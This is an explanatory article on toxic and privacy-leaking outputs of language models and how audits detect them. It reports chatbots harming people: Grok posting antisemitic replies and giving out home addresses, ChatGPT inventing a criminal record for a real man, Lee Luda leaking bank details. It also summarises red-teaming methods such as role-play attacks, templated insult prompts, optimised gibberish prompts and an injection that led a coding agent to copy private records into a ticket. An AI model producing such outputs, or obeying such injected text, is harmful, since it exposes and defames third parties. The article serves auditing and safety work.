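# Toxic and private-information outputs from language models: why these rare failures matter and how audits detect them

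## Toxic outputs, private-information outputs and what an audit of a language model does

A language model is a program that continues text. People give it a prompt, which may be a question, a document or a whole conversation, and it produces a completion. Chat assistants, customer-service bots and coding tools all run on language models. Developers train these models on very large collections of text, much of it from the web, that include abuse and personal details. Some completions therefore insult or threaten people (toxic outputs), and some reveal personal data (private-information outputs). An audit is a deliberate search for these outputs, which developers and outside testers carry out before a model's release and while people are using it.

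### How a model turns a prompt into text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes a probability for every token on the list, namely how likely it is to come next. Software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer sequence. The probability of a whole completion *o* after a prompt *x* is the product of the steps:

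p(o | x) = p(o₁ | x) × p(o₂ | x, o₁) × … × p(oₙ | x, o₁, …, oₙ₋₁)

The software that runs a language model can pick each token in different ways. *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization* (Jones, Dragan and colleagues, 2023) audits models under greedy decoding, where the software takes the most probable token at every step, so a prompt always gets the same completion. Random sampling draws each token in proportion to its probability, so the same prompt can have many completions.

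Suppose the prompt is "The neighbour who borrowed my ladder is", and the model gives "late" a probability of 60%, "kind" 39% and "an" 1%. After "an", it gives "idiot" 10%. Greedy decoding always continues with "late". Plain sampling produces the insult in one completion out of a thousand on average, so an auditor who reads a single completion will almost certainly miss it.

Many systems shorten the list of possible tokens before they draw one. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) tested a chatbot using nucleus sampling, which keeps the top-ranked tokens until their probabilities add up to a set share (0.8 in this case) and discards the rest. At that setting, "an" is discarded in the ladder example, so this prompt cannot produce the insult. Because findings about a model depend partly on its sampling settings, an auditor should test with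 the settings the product uses.

### Toxic outputs

A toxic output is a completion that insults, threatens, demeans or sexually harasses a person or group. Some published definitions are narrower or broader. *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says* (2026), which compares 17 taxonomies, records that Llama Guard, a family of safety classifiers from Meta, has a "Hate" category for completions that demean or dehumanise people because of sensitive personal characteristics. Calling a user an idiot would fall outside that category. *Large Language Models for Toxic Language Detection in Low-Resource Balkan Languages* (2025) uses a broader definition that covers any communication that causes emotional or psychological harm, including sarcastic jabs and jokes.

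Even with an agreed definition of toxicity, people disagree about which posts are toxic. *ModelCitizens* (Suvarna, Chance and colleagues, 2025) recruited 828 people in the United States to rate posts about eight groups that often face abuse online. Each post got six ratings, half of them from members of the group it was about. Members and outsiders disagreed on 27.5% of posts. Outsiders more often saw toxicity where members saw none, but they tended to miss harm that members recognised in posts about Asian people. Agreement among raters ranged from 0.30 to 0.47 depending on the group, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Showing raters a surrounding conversation changed some ratings from harmless to toxic and others from toxic to harmless.

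These posts all came from a collection of machine-written statements about minorities, so we can't infer from the 27.5% figure how often people would disagree about everyday completions. Agreement can also be much higher. In the Balkan-language work, two annotators who shared one definition and had watched the videos under discussion labelled the comments separately and agreed on 94% of them. This is good evidence that two people can apply a definition consistently, but weak evidence that the people targeted by the comments would label them the same way.

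Some disagreement among raters is error, and *ToxiREX* (2026) separates labelling mistakes from differences of perspective. More training can remove mistakes, but it will not settle whether a slur that a community has reclaimed is abusive in a given sentence. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) treats that kind of disagreement as information about the raters' social position that should be kept rather than averaged away. An auditor has to decide whose judgement counts before testing starts, and Suvarna and colleagues chose that of the targeted group's members.

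### Private-information outputs

A private-information output is a completion that discloses data about an identifiable person in a setting where it should not appear. For example, a patient's diagnosis belongs in a letter to her doctor but not in a reply to her employer. Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position*, rely here on contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory for judging a flow of information by five things: its sender, its subject, its recipient, the type of information, and the terms on which it is shared.

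Llama Guard's "Privacy" category covers "sensitive, nonpublic personal information", which leaves out sensitive information that is publicly accessible. Mireshghallah and Li give an example in which ChatGPT's research tool found the name of a person's cat in a comment in a web page's code. Anyone could have found the name there, but websites also use pets' names as answers to security questions when people have lost their passwords.

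Personal data in a completion can come from four sources: memorised training data, the prompt or retrieved documents, inference from clues, and invention.

Memorisation is the source researchers have studied most. Perez and colleagues asked a chatbot built on Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model from DeepMind, 100,000 machine-written questions requesting a phone number. Its replies contained 2,790 different numbers, of which 479 were in the training data. Seventy-two of those appeared there exactly once, including some real mobile numbers. Mireshghallah and Li think the field overrates this danger. They argue that a model seldom repeats text that appeared fewer than four times in its main training, and they worry more about fine-tuning, the later stage in which developers train a model repeatedly on a small and often more personal data set. The 72 numbers are some evidence against the claim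 that models seldom repeat rare text, though 72 is a small number for 100,000 questions that all asked for a phone number.

A model can reveal private data that it hasn't memorised if the data is in its prompt. A company may connect its model to customer records, an inbox or a search engine, and whatever the system fetches becomes part of the prompt. Mireshghallah and Li describe a case in which an attacker tricked a coding agent with full access to a database into reading private records and writing them into a support ticket. The cat's name was also in the prompt, since it came from a page that the tool had fetched.

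A model can also reveal private facts that nobody supplied, by inferring them. It can work out where someone lives from an apparently anonymous photograph, or estimate a person's age from innocuous remarks. Searching the training data and the prompt for the revealed fact would therefore find no match.

Invented information differs from the other kinds because, strictly speaking, it discloses nothing. The other 2,311 phone numbers in the Gopher test were not in the training data, so the chatbot presumably made them up, but a made-up number may still belong to someone. False claims about a named person are more serious. Llama Guard puts these in a separate category, "Defamation", when they are verifiably false and likely to injure a living person's reputation. A reader cannot tell from the completion whether a claim is true, and the person named faces the consequences either way, so an audit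 for private information that ignored inventions would miss much of what it should find.

A break-in at the company that stores users' conversations can expose far more private information than a model's outputs can. Testing the model will not reveal the break-in, because it doesn't involve the model's outputs.

### Why auditors look for both

Jones and colleagues list both toxic outputs and leaks of private information among the failures that audits should uncover. The harms differ, but it makes sense to group them because hardly any product is meant to produce either. Some other hazards depend on context. *AILuminate* (2025), a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, puts these in a separate group because some products may be meant to produce sexual content, for instance.

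Both are also uncommon in ordinary use, though their rates vary considerably. Perez and colleagues sent the Gopher chatbot half a million conversation-opening questions, and a classifier marked 3.7% of the replies as offensive. That rate is not especially low, but only a hand-written prompt guided this chatbot's behavior. When the same team asked for home addresses 100,000 times, one reply contained an address, and it looked made up. Even low rates matter because a model in public use handles far more conversations than any test can simulate. Skapars and Manino (2026) point out in *BLOOM-WILT* that ordinary users may therefore routinely encounter failures that testers saw rarely or never. These failures expose the provider to legal and reputational harm, and the person insulted or exposed may suffer much more.

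Software can do part of the checking. A classifier can score a completion for abuse, and a few lines of code can find strings in the format of a US Social Security number. Perez and colleagues found 825 distinct strings in that format. Thirty-two were in the training data, and of those, 31 looked fake and one was possibly real. Identifying that one took the training data and some human judgement.

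### The parts of an audit

"Audit" has a broader meaning in AI policy than in technical work. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) use it for independent verification of a company's safety and security claims, with access to confidential information and attention to the whole organisation. In the technical sense, auditors search one model for instances of one undesired behaviour, called the audit target. A technical audit has five parts: naming the target, scoring completions, searching for prompts that produce the behaviour, estimating how often it occurs, and monitoring the system in use.

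A harmless target can show all five. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models developed a habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. Skapars and Manino then used "goblin fixation" as a harmless test case for automated auditing.

The auditor first defines the target output precisely enough to exclude innocent cases. For example, Skapars and Manino counted a conversation only if the model brought up goblins unprompted. Without that condition, they would also have counted goblins in fairy tales that users had requested.

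An audit next needs a way to score completions. OpenAI counted words and found that "goblin" appeared in ChatGPT's completions 175% more often after GPT-5.1's release. Counting words is quick but crude. When OpenAI extended its search to other creatures, most uses of "frog" turned out to be legitimate. Skapars and Manino instead had a language model rate each conversation from 0 to 10. Jones and colleagues write the score as a mathematical function of the prompt and completion, called the auditing objective, which a computer can then try to maximise.

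Then the auditor searches for prompts that lead to the behaviour. OpenAI could search real traffic, and it found that users who had selected a "Nerdy" personality received 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions. Per response, that is nearly eighty times the rate in the rest of ChatGPT. An auditor without traffic has to invent the conversations. Skapars and Manino built on BLOOM, an open-source tool that uses one language model to devise scenarios and play the user. They ran 100 three-turn scenarios for each of eight behaviours. With the basic form of the tool, goblin mentions were the hardest behaviour to elicit, because the simulated user could not mention goblins first.

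Estimating how often a behaviour occurs is different from searching for it, though people easily confuse the two. A hundred scenarios designed to bring out goblins do not resemble what the public types, so the share that succeeds measures how readily the behaviour appears under pressure, not its rate in daily use. OpenAI could count how often goblins appeared in daily use because the model was already out. Before release, an auditor has to estimate the rate because there is no public use to count.

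The last part of an audit is continued monitoring. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026 and removed the training signal behind the habit, but GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, and mentions of goblins increased again. Brundage and colleagues warn that a correct audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as models, software and users change. The parts of an audit can also happen in a different order. OpenAI's inquiry, for example, started with complaints from users.

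An audit searches for failures, whereas a fixed benchmark puts the same prompts to every model and compares the scores. A benchmark makes comparison easy, but a developer who knows its prompts can fix the model's responses to them without fixing the underlying flaw. An auditor changes the prompts in response to the model's outputs, so the results depend on how good the search is. Basic BLOOM made one small model, Qwen3.5-4B, look safer than another, Llama-3.2-3B, by more than 30 points on three harmful behaviours. When Skapars and Manino searched harder, the difference disappeared. For the same reason, an audit that finds nothing is evidence about the kinds of prompt the auditor tried, but only weak evidence about other kinds.

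### What the auditor can see

How thoroughly an auditor can search depends on their access to the model. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines black-box access as the ability to send prompts and read what comes back. White-box access lets the auditor inspect the model's weights (the numbers set by training), its internal values as it runs, and its gradients, which show how small changes would alter the result. It also lets the auditor train the model further. Grey-box access lies between the two, for example when an auditor can read the probabilities of the next token.

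*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for any audit, and rightly notes that it lets the auditor test the system as it would behave in practice. Earlier that year, Casper and colleagues had argued that black-box access alone is not enough for a rigorous audit. An auditor with only black-box access cannot study a model apart from the filters around it, so a model that never produces an insult looks the same as one whose insults a filter catches. The auditor also lacks access to gradients, which make the search for prompts that cause bad outputs much more efficient.

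Even white-box access is not enough to fully audit a model for private information, because it typically does not include the training data. Perez and colleagues could separate 479 memorised phone numbers from 2,311 others because they could search Gopher's training data. An outsider with only the weights would have had no direct way to tell which of the 2,790 numbers were memorised. Casper and colleagues call access to such material "outside-the-box", and OpenAI also used it to solve the goblin case. OpenAI compared completions from training with the rewards they had earned, and found that the reward for the Nerdy personality favoured completions with goblins or gremlins in 76.2% of the data sets it checked. A black-box auditor could have counted the mentions of goblins, and perhaps traced them to the Nerdy setting, but could not have seen the reward.

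## The harm done by a rare toxic or privacy-breaching output

A few completions containing abuse or somebody's home address can shut down a product or endanger a person who has never used it. By contrast, a model that keeps mentioning goblins may annoy its users but harms nobody.

### Abuse posted in public

In March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot for Americans aged 18 to 24, on Twitter. Within 24 hours a group of users got it to post racist and sexual tweets, which went to more than 50,000 followers, according to Perez and colleagues. By the time Microsoft took it offline, Tay had tweeted more than 96,000 times, including harmless tweets, according to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*.

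Microsoft's *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016) describes the filters, stress tests and studies with diverse groups of users that preceded Tay's launch. The company also ran a chatbot in China, XiaoIce, which had some 40 million users and, by the company's account, had gone well. Microsoft blamed Tay's tweets on a coordinated attack that exploited a vulnerability, and admitted to "a critical oversight" in its preparations.

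Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, answers people publicly on X (formerly Twitter). A routine update led it to post antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler on 8 July 2025, sometimes without any prompting, as Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports. It also posted vulgar comments about politicians in Turkey and Poland, according to the Associated Press' *Musk's AI company scrubs posts after Grok chatbot makes comments praising Hitler* (2025).

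Musk's first explanation was that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". xAI then said that an update on the night of 7 July had brought back old instructions, which told Grok that it was not afraid to offend people and that it should reflect the tone of the post it was answering and reply like a human. The update was live for 16 hours and led Grok to echo extremist posts. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, points to another change, a line xAI had added to Grok's published instructions over the preceding holiday weekend that told it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims.

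Musk's explanation cannot account for the posts that nobody prompted. xAI's explanation is more detailed, but it comes from the company itself, and the statement as Engadget quotes it does not mention the change that Czopek found. If either of the two later accounts is right, a few lines of instructions altered a system already in public use, so a clean audit in June would have been poor evidence of how Grok would behave in July.

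xAI paused Grok's replies and deleted posts. A Turkish court ordered what early reports called a ban on Grok, though Global Voices' *Turkey becomes the first to censor AI chatbot Grok* (2025) makes clear that the order blocked only some of its content, about 50 posts. Poland's digital minister said he would report Grok to the European Commission, which summoned xAI's representatives to a meeting the following week, as described by Swindle (2025), in *Twitter AI’s Spree of Antisemitic Answers Provokes European Union Meeting*. One man told Mint that hundreds of Grok's posts described violence against him, and that he was considering legal action against X.

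### Private details, real and invented

In December 2020, Scatter Lab launched Lee Luda, a South Korean chatbot with the persona of a 20-year-old student, on Facebook Messenger. It had hundreds of thousands of users within weeks, and they complained of racist, homophobic and ableist language. Kim (2021) reported in *Kakao hit for mishandling customer data* that the chatbot also gave out names, addresses and bank account numbers. Scatter Lab suspended the service 19 days after launch.

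DW's *'Deepfakes' rattle South Korea's tech culture* describes the chatbot as "effectively hijacked by users", and some users may well have baited it into abuse. But the other people's bank details in its replies came from Scatter Lab's data. The company also ran a dating-advice app, to which people submitted their chats from KakaoTalk, South Korea's main messaging service. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea*, it trained Luda on about 9.4 billion of these messages from 600,000 users without deleting or encrypting names, phone numbers or addresses. It then loaded 100 million messages by women in their twenties into a database from which Luda picked its replies, so people who chatted with Luda were reading messages that real women had written to somebody else.

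In April 2021 South Korea's privacy regulator fined Scatter Lab 103.3 million won (about $92,900) for eight violations. The regulator found that a mention of "New Service Development" in the apps' terms did not count as consent. The company had also posted 1,431 of the messages on GitHub, a public site for sharing code, and they still contained 22 first names and 34 locations.

In its second incident, Grok disclosed people's home addresses without leaking training data. In December 2025 Dupré, in *Elon Musk’s Grok AI Is Doxxing Home Addresses of Everyday People*, reported giving the free version of Grok the names of 33 people who were not public figures and asking for their addresses. Ten replies gave a correct and current home address, seven gave a former one, and four gave a correct work address. In about a dozen cases Grok returned details of other people, often with similar names. Many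 replies included phone numbers, email addresses or relatives' names that Dupré had not requested. ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude refused similar requests.

Dupré suggests that Grok searched websites that collect and publish personal records, and combined the results with social media and workplace pages. xAI did not respond to her questions. Thirty-three names is a small sample, but ten correct addresses is a high rate for a behaviour that xAI's terms of service forbid. Few ordinary conversations include a request for a stranger's address, however, so an auditor who sampled everyday prompts could easily have recorded this as a rare failure or missed it.

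The last of these cases involves invented information. In March 2025 noyb (2025), a privacy organisation in Vienna, complained to Norway's data protection authority on behalf of a man with no public profile. When he asked ChatGPT who he was, it replied that a court had convicted him of serious violent crimes, though nobody had ever accused him of a crime. The reply correctly gave his home town and number of children, which would have made the rest more believable to anyone who knew him slightly.

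noyb attributes the story to the way language models pick likely words. OpenAI's own terms warn that output may not "accurately reflect real people, places, or facts". When the man complained, OpenAI sent him a template answer. It has since released a model that searches the web, and noyb accepts that this may make a repeat less likely.

The complaint documents one conversation, so it cannot show how often ChatGPT would have told the same story. noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025) argues that the case is not isolated, because ChatGPT had already falsely accused other people of corruption and child abuse. Those examples are good evidence that this type of failure recurs, but they don't show how often either.

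### What a one-in-a-million failure adds up to

If a model fails on a share *p* of prompts and people send it *n* prompts, the expected number of failures is *np*. If failures are independent, the chance of no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

ChatGPT reportedly receives more than 2.5 billion messages a day, a figure cited by Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*. If one message in a million led to a bad output, ChatGPT would produce 2,500 of them a day, or one about every 35 seconds. The same failure rate looks very different in tests of different sizes:

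| Prompts sent | Expected failures | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1 million | 1 | 63% |
| 3 million | 3 | 95% |
| 2.5 billion | 2,500 | practically 100% |

An auditor who sends 100,000 prompts like the ones the public sends has a 90% chance of finding no failures. The model could then fail thousands of times on its first day of public use.

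The one-in-a-million rate is only an illustration, since nobody has measured the actual rate for ChatGPT as a whole. The rate also varies with the prompt, so *p* has to be an average over all the prompts people send. The expected number of failures is still *np*, whether or not failures are independent, but the formula for the chance of at least one failure assumes independence.

Real failures tend to come in bursts. Suppose a model never fails on 999 days out of 1,000, but on the remaining day a faulty update makes it fail on one message in a thousand. Its long-run average is still one failure per million messages, but at ChatGPT's volume, 2.5 million failures would occur on that one day. Grok's 16-hour failure in July 2025 was more like such a burst than a steady rate of failure, and no amount of testing on unaffected days would have revealed the problem.

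A count of outputs also doesn't measure how many people they reach. ChatGPT showed its false story to one man in a private conversation, while a single tweet from Tay could reach tens of thousands of followers.

### Why the harm doesn't average out

If 2,500 out of 2.5 billion messages are toxic or reveal private information, the failure rate is only one in a million, but the harm falls on the people those 2,500 messages are about or addressed to. The useful answers that everyone else received do not make up for that harm.

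Much of the harm is also permanent. xAI deleted Grok's posts, but reporters were already working from screenshots. Scatter Lab's messages were on GitHub from October 2019 to January 2021, which gave anyone more than a year to copy them. A developer can retrain a model to stop giving out an address, but people who have read the address still know it. A leaked medical diagnosis can do more lasting harm than a leaked phone number, which a person can change with some trouble.

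The harm from abusive output varies more. When a chatbot insults someone in a private conversation, the user knows that a machine wrote the insult and can close the window, so the harm is usually small, though a user already in distress may take it much harder. Hundreds of public posts describing an attack on a named man can do more harm, because his neighbours and any would-be attacker can read them too.

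In that case, as in several others, the person harmed was not the one using the chatbot. Grok gave out the addresses of people who had not asked it anything. Lee Luda's training data presumably included messages from people who had never installed Scatter Lab's apps, because a chat log records both sides of a conversation.

This makes such failures hard for a company to notice. Someone who doesn't use a chatbot can't flag its outputs in the app, and probably doesn't know that anything has happened. The Norwegian man found the false story only because he asked ChatGPT about himself. A user who wanted a stranger's address and got it has no reason to complain, so a company that judged its model by user satisfaction would count that disclosure as a success.

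### What the law requires

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the main law on personal data in a model's outputs in the European Union and Norway. noyb's complaint rests on Article 5(1)(d), which requires companies to keep personal data accurate and to take every reasonable step to erase or correct what is wrong. This duty applies to minor errors as well as serious ones. Christakis's *AI Hallucinations and the GDPR* mentions an earlier noyb complaint about a wrong date of birth.

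It isn't obvious how OpenAI could comply, because a model's weights contain no line about the man that an engineer could edit, as a database would. noyb therefore asks the regulator to order OpenAI to delete the output and to fine-tune the model until it gives accurate results about him. It also asks for a temporary limit on OpenAI's processing of his data, and suggests a fine. OpenAI could instead filter the output before it reaches users, but the model might still produce it.

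noyb argued that Norway should decide the complaint because OpenAI's Dublin office had no real control over ChatGPT, but by June 2025 the Irish Data Protection Commission had become the lead authority. More than eighteen months after filing the complaint, noyb still lists it as pending.

The one large European fine for ChatGPT has also been annulled. In November 2024 Italy's data protection authority fined OpenAI €15 million after finding, among other things, that it lacked an adequate legal basis for training on personal data and had failed to report a data breach properly. The Court of Rome annulled the decision on 18 March 2026. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) calls the fine the only final GDPR enforcement action in Europe over the period when generative AI was first released to the public. The court had not yet published its reasons at that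 point, so it was unclear whether the judges rejected the findings or only the size of the penalty. The Italian authority could still appeal.

Regulators have achieved more through pressure than through fines. Within weeks of Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT in 2023, OpenAI introduced a privacy notice, an age check and a way to opt out of training. In 2024 Ireland's Data Protection Commission went to court to stop X from training Grok on European users' public posts, and X agreed to stop permanently.

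A more basic legal question is whether a model itself contains personal data, or whether only its outputs do. The GDPR does not apply to anonymous information. If people can extract someone's details from a model by prompting it, there is a strong case that the model is not anonymous and that the person has rights over the model as well as its outputs. The opposing argument is that weights are only numbers, and nobody can identify which ones hold a given person's address. On that view, the law applies to training on personal data and to generating it, but not to the model itself. Measurements of how much training text a model reproduces therefore matter legally as well as technically.

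The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national authorities, addressed the data-protection aspects of AI models in its Opinion 28/2024. These issues also affect customers who use the models. Statens It, the Danish government's IT agency, asks in its memo *Notat vedrørende AI-modellers anonymitet og statslige dataansvarliges databeskyttelsesretlige forpligtelser* whether the models inside Microsoft's Copilot contain personal data, and whether a supplier's unlawful data collection affects an agency that later uses the product.

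Data-protection law applies less easily to toxic outputs, because an insult may disclose nothing about anyone. Because Grok posts on a social network, politicians who wanted action over its July posts were able to turn to the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, which requires social networks to protect their users or face heavy fines.

### How much these harms matter

The worst cases of these failures are minor compared with the worst cases of other things AI might do, such as helping someone attack a hospital's computers. None of the reports above describes a death or a physical injury, and a safety team with a limited budget has good reason to spend most of it elsewhere.

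That is a weaker reason not to audit for these outputs at all. The harms are already happening, and one of them, giving a stalker a current address, could lead to violence. Checking for them can also take little work, as Dupré's test of 33 names shows. Some of the methods also apply to graver failures. Liu and colleagues designed their technique to estimate the probability of rare outputs in general, and a model that writes toxic stories was one of their test cases.

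Dupré herself raises another objection, that the addresses were already on the web. Most sites that publish them break no US federal privacy law, and anyone with enough patience could have searched them. But these sites are crowded and hard to use, which gives people some protection, and Grok removed that difficulty. In *Dear Chatbots*, Sherman (2026) urges chatbot companies to stop contributing to this kind of exposure. Even if they all did, the records would still be for sale, so chatbot refusals reduce the danger but don't end it.

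Existing law deals with these harms only partly. South Korea's regulator needed no special AI law to punish Scatter Lab, and a court there later awarded damages. In June 2025 the court rejected the company's arguments that it had sufficiently disguised the data and that training a chatbot was scientific research, according to Hogan Lovells' *Class Action Plaintiffs v. Scatter Lab*. The awards ranged from 100,000 won (about $73) to 400,000 won per person, and Scatter Lab appealed, according to Lee (2025), *South Korean AI developer appeals court-ordered payouts in data-breach lawsuit*.

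Scatter Lab's original fine came to about 15 US cents for each of the 600,000 people whose messages it had used, which is hardly a deterrent. Damages could be a deterrent, since Scatter Lab would have owed 60 billion won, nearly 600 times the fine, if all 600,000 had sued and won the smallest award. But only people who sue can collect, and the ruling on damages came more than four years after Luda had shut down. Italy's regulator obtained quick changes from OpenAI on notices, opt-outs and age checks, but none of them required anyone to find out how often ChatGPT discloses or invents facts about a person.

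## Why people cannot list these failures in advance

A company cannot list in advance every prompt that will make its model insult someone or give out a home address. There are far too many possible prompts to try, and the few that cause failures are often ones nobody would think to write. Even a complete list would become outdated whenever the company retrained the model, edited its instructions or gained a new group of users.

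### Too many prompts, and few that fail

A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens can receive 50,000¹⁰, or about 10⁴⁷, different prompts of just ten tokens. Nearly all of them are gibberish, but real conversations can run to thousands of tokens, and even the sensible ones are far too many to test.

Prompts that make a model fail can be rare even among those written for that purpose. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 214,271 attempts to break 30 chatbot puzzles on Crucible, a public site for practising red teaming (attacking a system to find its faults). Only 1.97% of the attempts worked, and on the hardest puzzle only 0.03% did. Dreadnode, the company that runs the site, protects these chatbots against attack, so we can't assume that an ordinary product would fail as rarely. But the users knew what they were trying to make each chatbot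 do, while an auditor looking for any abusive completion has a much vaguer goal.

### What a clean test shows

Since nobody can try every prompt, testers try a sample. If the sample produces no failures, a short calculation gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible. For a failure rate *p*, the chance of no failures in *m* independent trials is, as before, (1 − p)ᵐ. Setting that chance to 5% gives:

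(1 − p)ᵐ = 0.05

m × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/m

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when *p* is small. The result, 3/m, is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. If the true rate were higher, at least 95% of such tests would have found at least one failure.

After 1,000 clean trials, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.3%. If the public then sends the model a million prompts, the test result is consistent with anywhere from zero to about 3,000 failures. A tester would need three million clean trials to lower the bound to one in a million. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong, et al., 2025) points out that typical test sets contain only hundreds or thousands of prompts.

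Even the 0.3% figure is too low if the trials aren't independent. Suppose a tester has 20 ideas and writes each of them in 50 ways. If all 50 wordings of an idea tend to succeed or fail together, the tester has run only about 20 trials, and the bound is 14%. Repeating a prompt under greedy decoding gives no new information. Repetition can help under random sampling, because a prompt that looks safe once may fail later.

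The bound also holds only if people use the model as the testers did. Results from a thousand polite questions about cooking give no bound on how often the model fails when users are angry. A developer can match real use more closely by testing on prompts from a trial release, but Jones, Tong and colleagues note that this doesn't cover changes in use over time. Finally, the bound holds only if the tester recognises every failure. If a classifier misses half of them, the bound doubles.

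### Prompts that testers do not try

In the best-known record of what people try, *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) asked 324 crowdworkers in the United States to talk to Anthropic's chatbots and "make the AI behave badly". The workers made 38,961 attempts and rated about 35% of them successful. The gaps in what they tried are still instructive, even though the models are long obsolete, because those gaps come from the people.

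The models had learned from computer code as well as prose, yet the researchers saw no attempts to get harmful code out of them. The crowdworkers' data also contained no attacks that asked a model to play a malevolent character, although Anthropic's own staff had found in informal testing that this would make one model produce abuse. About 50 people made some 80% of the attempts, and some of them reused one template, asking each time for an insult about a different group or one that started with a different letter. This was a sensible way to earn money because the task paid by the batch, but it means that the 38,961 attempts amount to far fewer independent trials.

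The workers tried 916 times to obtain private information. Some of the addresses they obtained seemed to be made up, and the researchers found it hard to check whether the Social Security numbers were real. Reviewers also often disagreed about whether an attempt of any kind had succeeded. On a measure where 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement with each other and with the workers' own ratings was 0.32 when attempts were rated on a five-point scale, and 0.49 when the researchers reduced the ratings to success or failure.

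Despite these gaps, the workers exposed a weakness that a fixed list of prompts had missed. In Anthropic's earlier tests with fixed prompts, showing a model 14 examples of good behaviour had made it noticeably less toxic, but the examples made no clear difference when people improvised their prompts. Ganguli and colleagues suggest that the fixed prompts may have been less hostile than a person in conversation.

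What testers try also depends on their instructions. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*. The instructions ranged from a single sentence to more than 500 words. Some did not define harm, while others listed categories of harm with criteria for each. The researchers then took five real sets of instructions, from organisations including Anthropic and Meta, and rewrote each for three areas of harm at three levels of detail. They gave all 45 versions to the same attacking model, which made 22,500 attacks on five other models.

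Attacks succeeded more often when the instructions included examples, and less often when they defined the harm. Very general and very specific descriptions of the harm both worked better than descriptions in between. Because the attacker was a language model, the experiment is only indirect evidence about people. The results on examples and definitions also come from only five original texts, which differ in other ways. Still, the result on definitions is awkward for auditors, who need a precise definition to score completions. They could perhaps keep the definition for scoring and give a looser description to the people searching for failures.

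Some failures come from prompts that no instructions would lead a person to write. When Jones and colleagues used software to search for French prompts that made a small model reply in English, one result was "faire affluent lieu versdu", which isn't a sentence in any language.

Ordinary users are unlikely to send a string like that one, although an attacker can run the same search software. They are much more likely to send prompts in ordinary language that no tester would think of. Of the 115 workers in Ganguli and colleagues' study who answered a survey about themselves, 82% were white and none was under 25. A public chatbot has users of all ages who speak many languages, and some of them may routinely ask questions that would never occur to those workers.

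### Predicting what a model will memorise

With private information, developers have the advantage of holding the training data, which contains everything the model could memorise, so they don't have to imagine it. They still have to work out which strings the finished model will reproduce, ideally before they pay to train it.

In *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models*, Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues (2023) tested whether a smaller or partly trained model could be used to predict which strings a large model would memorise. They used Pythia, a family of models of different sizes all trained on the same public text in the same order. They counted a string as memorised if a model, given 32 tokens of it, produced the next 32 exactly under greedy decoding. They then measured how many of the strings memorised by the 12-billion-parameter model had also been memorised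 by a smaller model, or by the same model partway through training.

| Model used for the prediction | Share of the final model's memorised strings it caught |
|---|---|
| 70 million parameters | 20% |
| 1.4 billion parameters | 55% |
| 6.9 billion parameters | 80% |
| 12 billion parameters, 16% of the way through training | 50% |
| 12 billion parameters, 86% of the way through training | 92% |

When a small model had memorised a string, the large one usually had too (96% of the time for the smallest). But a developer worried about a patient's record needs the opposite assurance, that a string the small model has not memorised is safe, and there the method fails. The smallest model missed four out of five strings. Even a model more than half the size of the final one missed a fifth. Waiting for the large model itself to reveal what it is memorising works better, but by the time it caught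 92%, the developer would have paid for most of the training. (An early draft of the paper gave much better figures for partly trained models, because of an error in the code that the researchers later corrected.)

Three years later, *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026), which Biderman co-wrote, still listed this as an open problem. It noted that repetition and recency alone don't explain which strings a model memorises.

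Within months, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) reported a more hopeful result in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*. They measured how strongly each training update pushed a Pythia model towards or away from a given string, then used those measurements and the model's error on the string to predict whether the final model would memorise it. Less than a tenth of the way through training, the predictions were 90.6% accurate for a model with 1 billion parameters and 88.3% accurate for one with 6.9 billion. Predictions based on the error alone were 84.4% and 77.3% accurate.

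Eichin and colleagues tested only 128 strings, though, and chose them so that half were memorised. The share in real training data is much smaller. If one string in 100 were memorised, and the method were right 90% of the time for both memorised and non-memorised strings, it would wrongly flag 11 strings for every memorised one it caught, and would miss a tenth of the memorised ones. Eichin and colleagues call the predictions a proof of concept and say that taking the measurements for a whole training set isn't feasible. They also could not reproduce 10–20% of the strings that Biderman and colleagues had recorded as memorised, probably because of tiny numerical differences between computers, so even the list of what a finished model has memorised is slightly uncertain.

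### Failures that did not exist when the tests ran

Even a perfect list of failures would describe only one model at one time. An update or a new tool can make the list out of date, as an update to Grok did in July 2025. A model that cannot search the web during an audit will not look up anyone's address, but it may do so once its developer connects it to a search engine.

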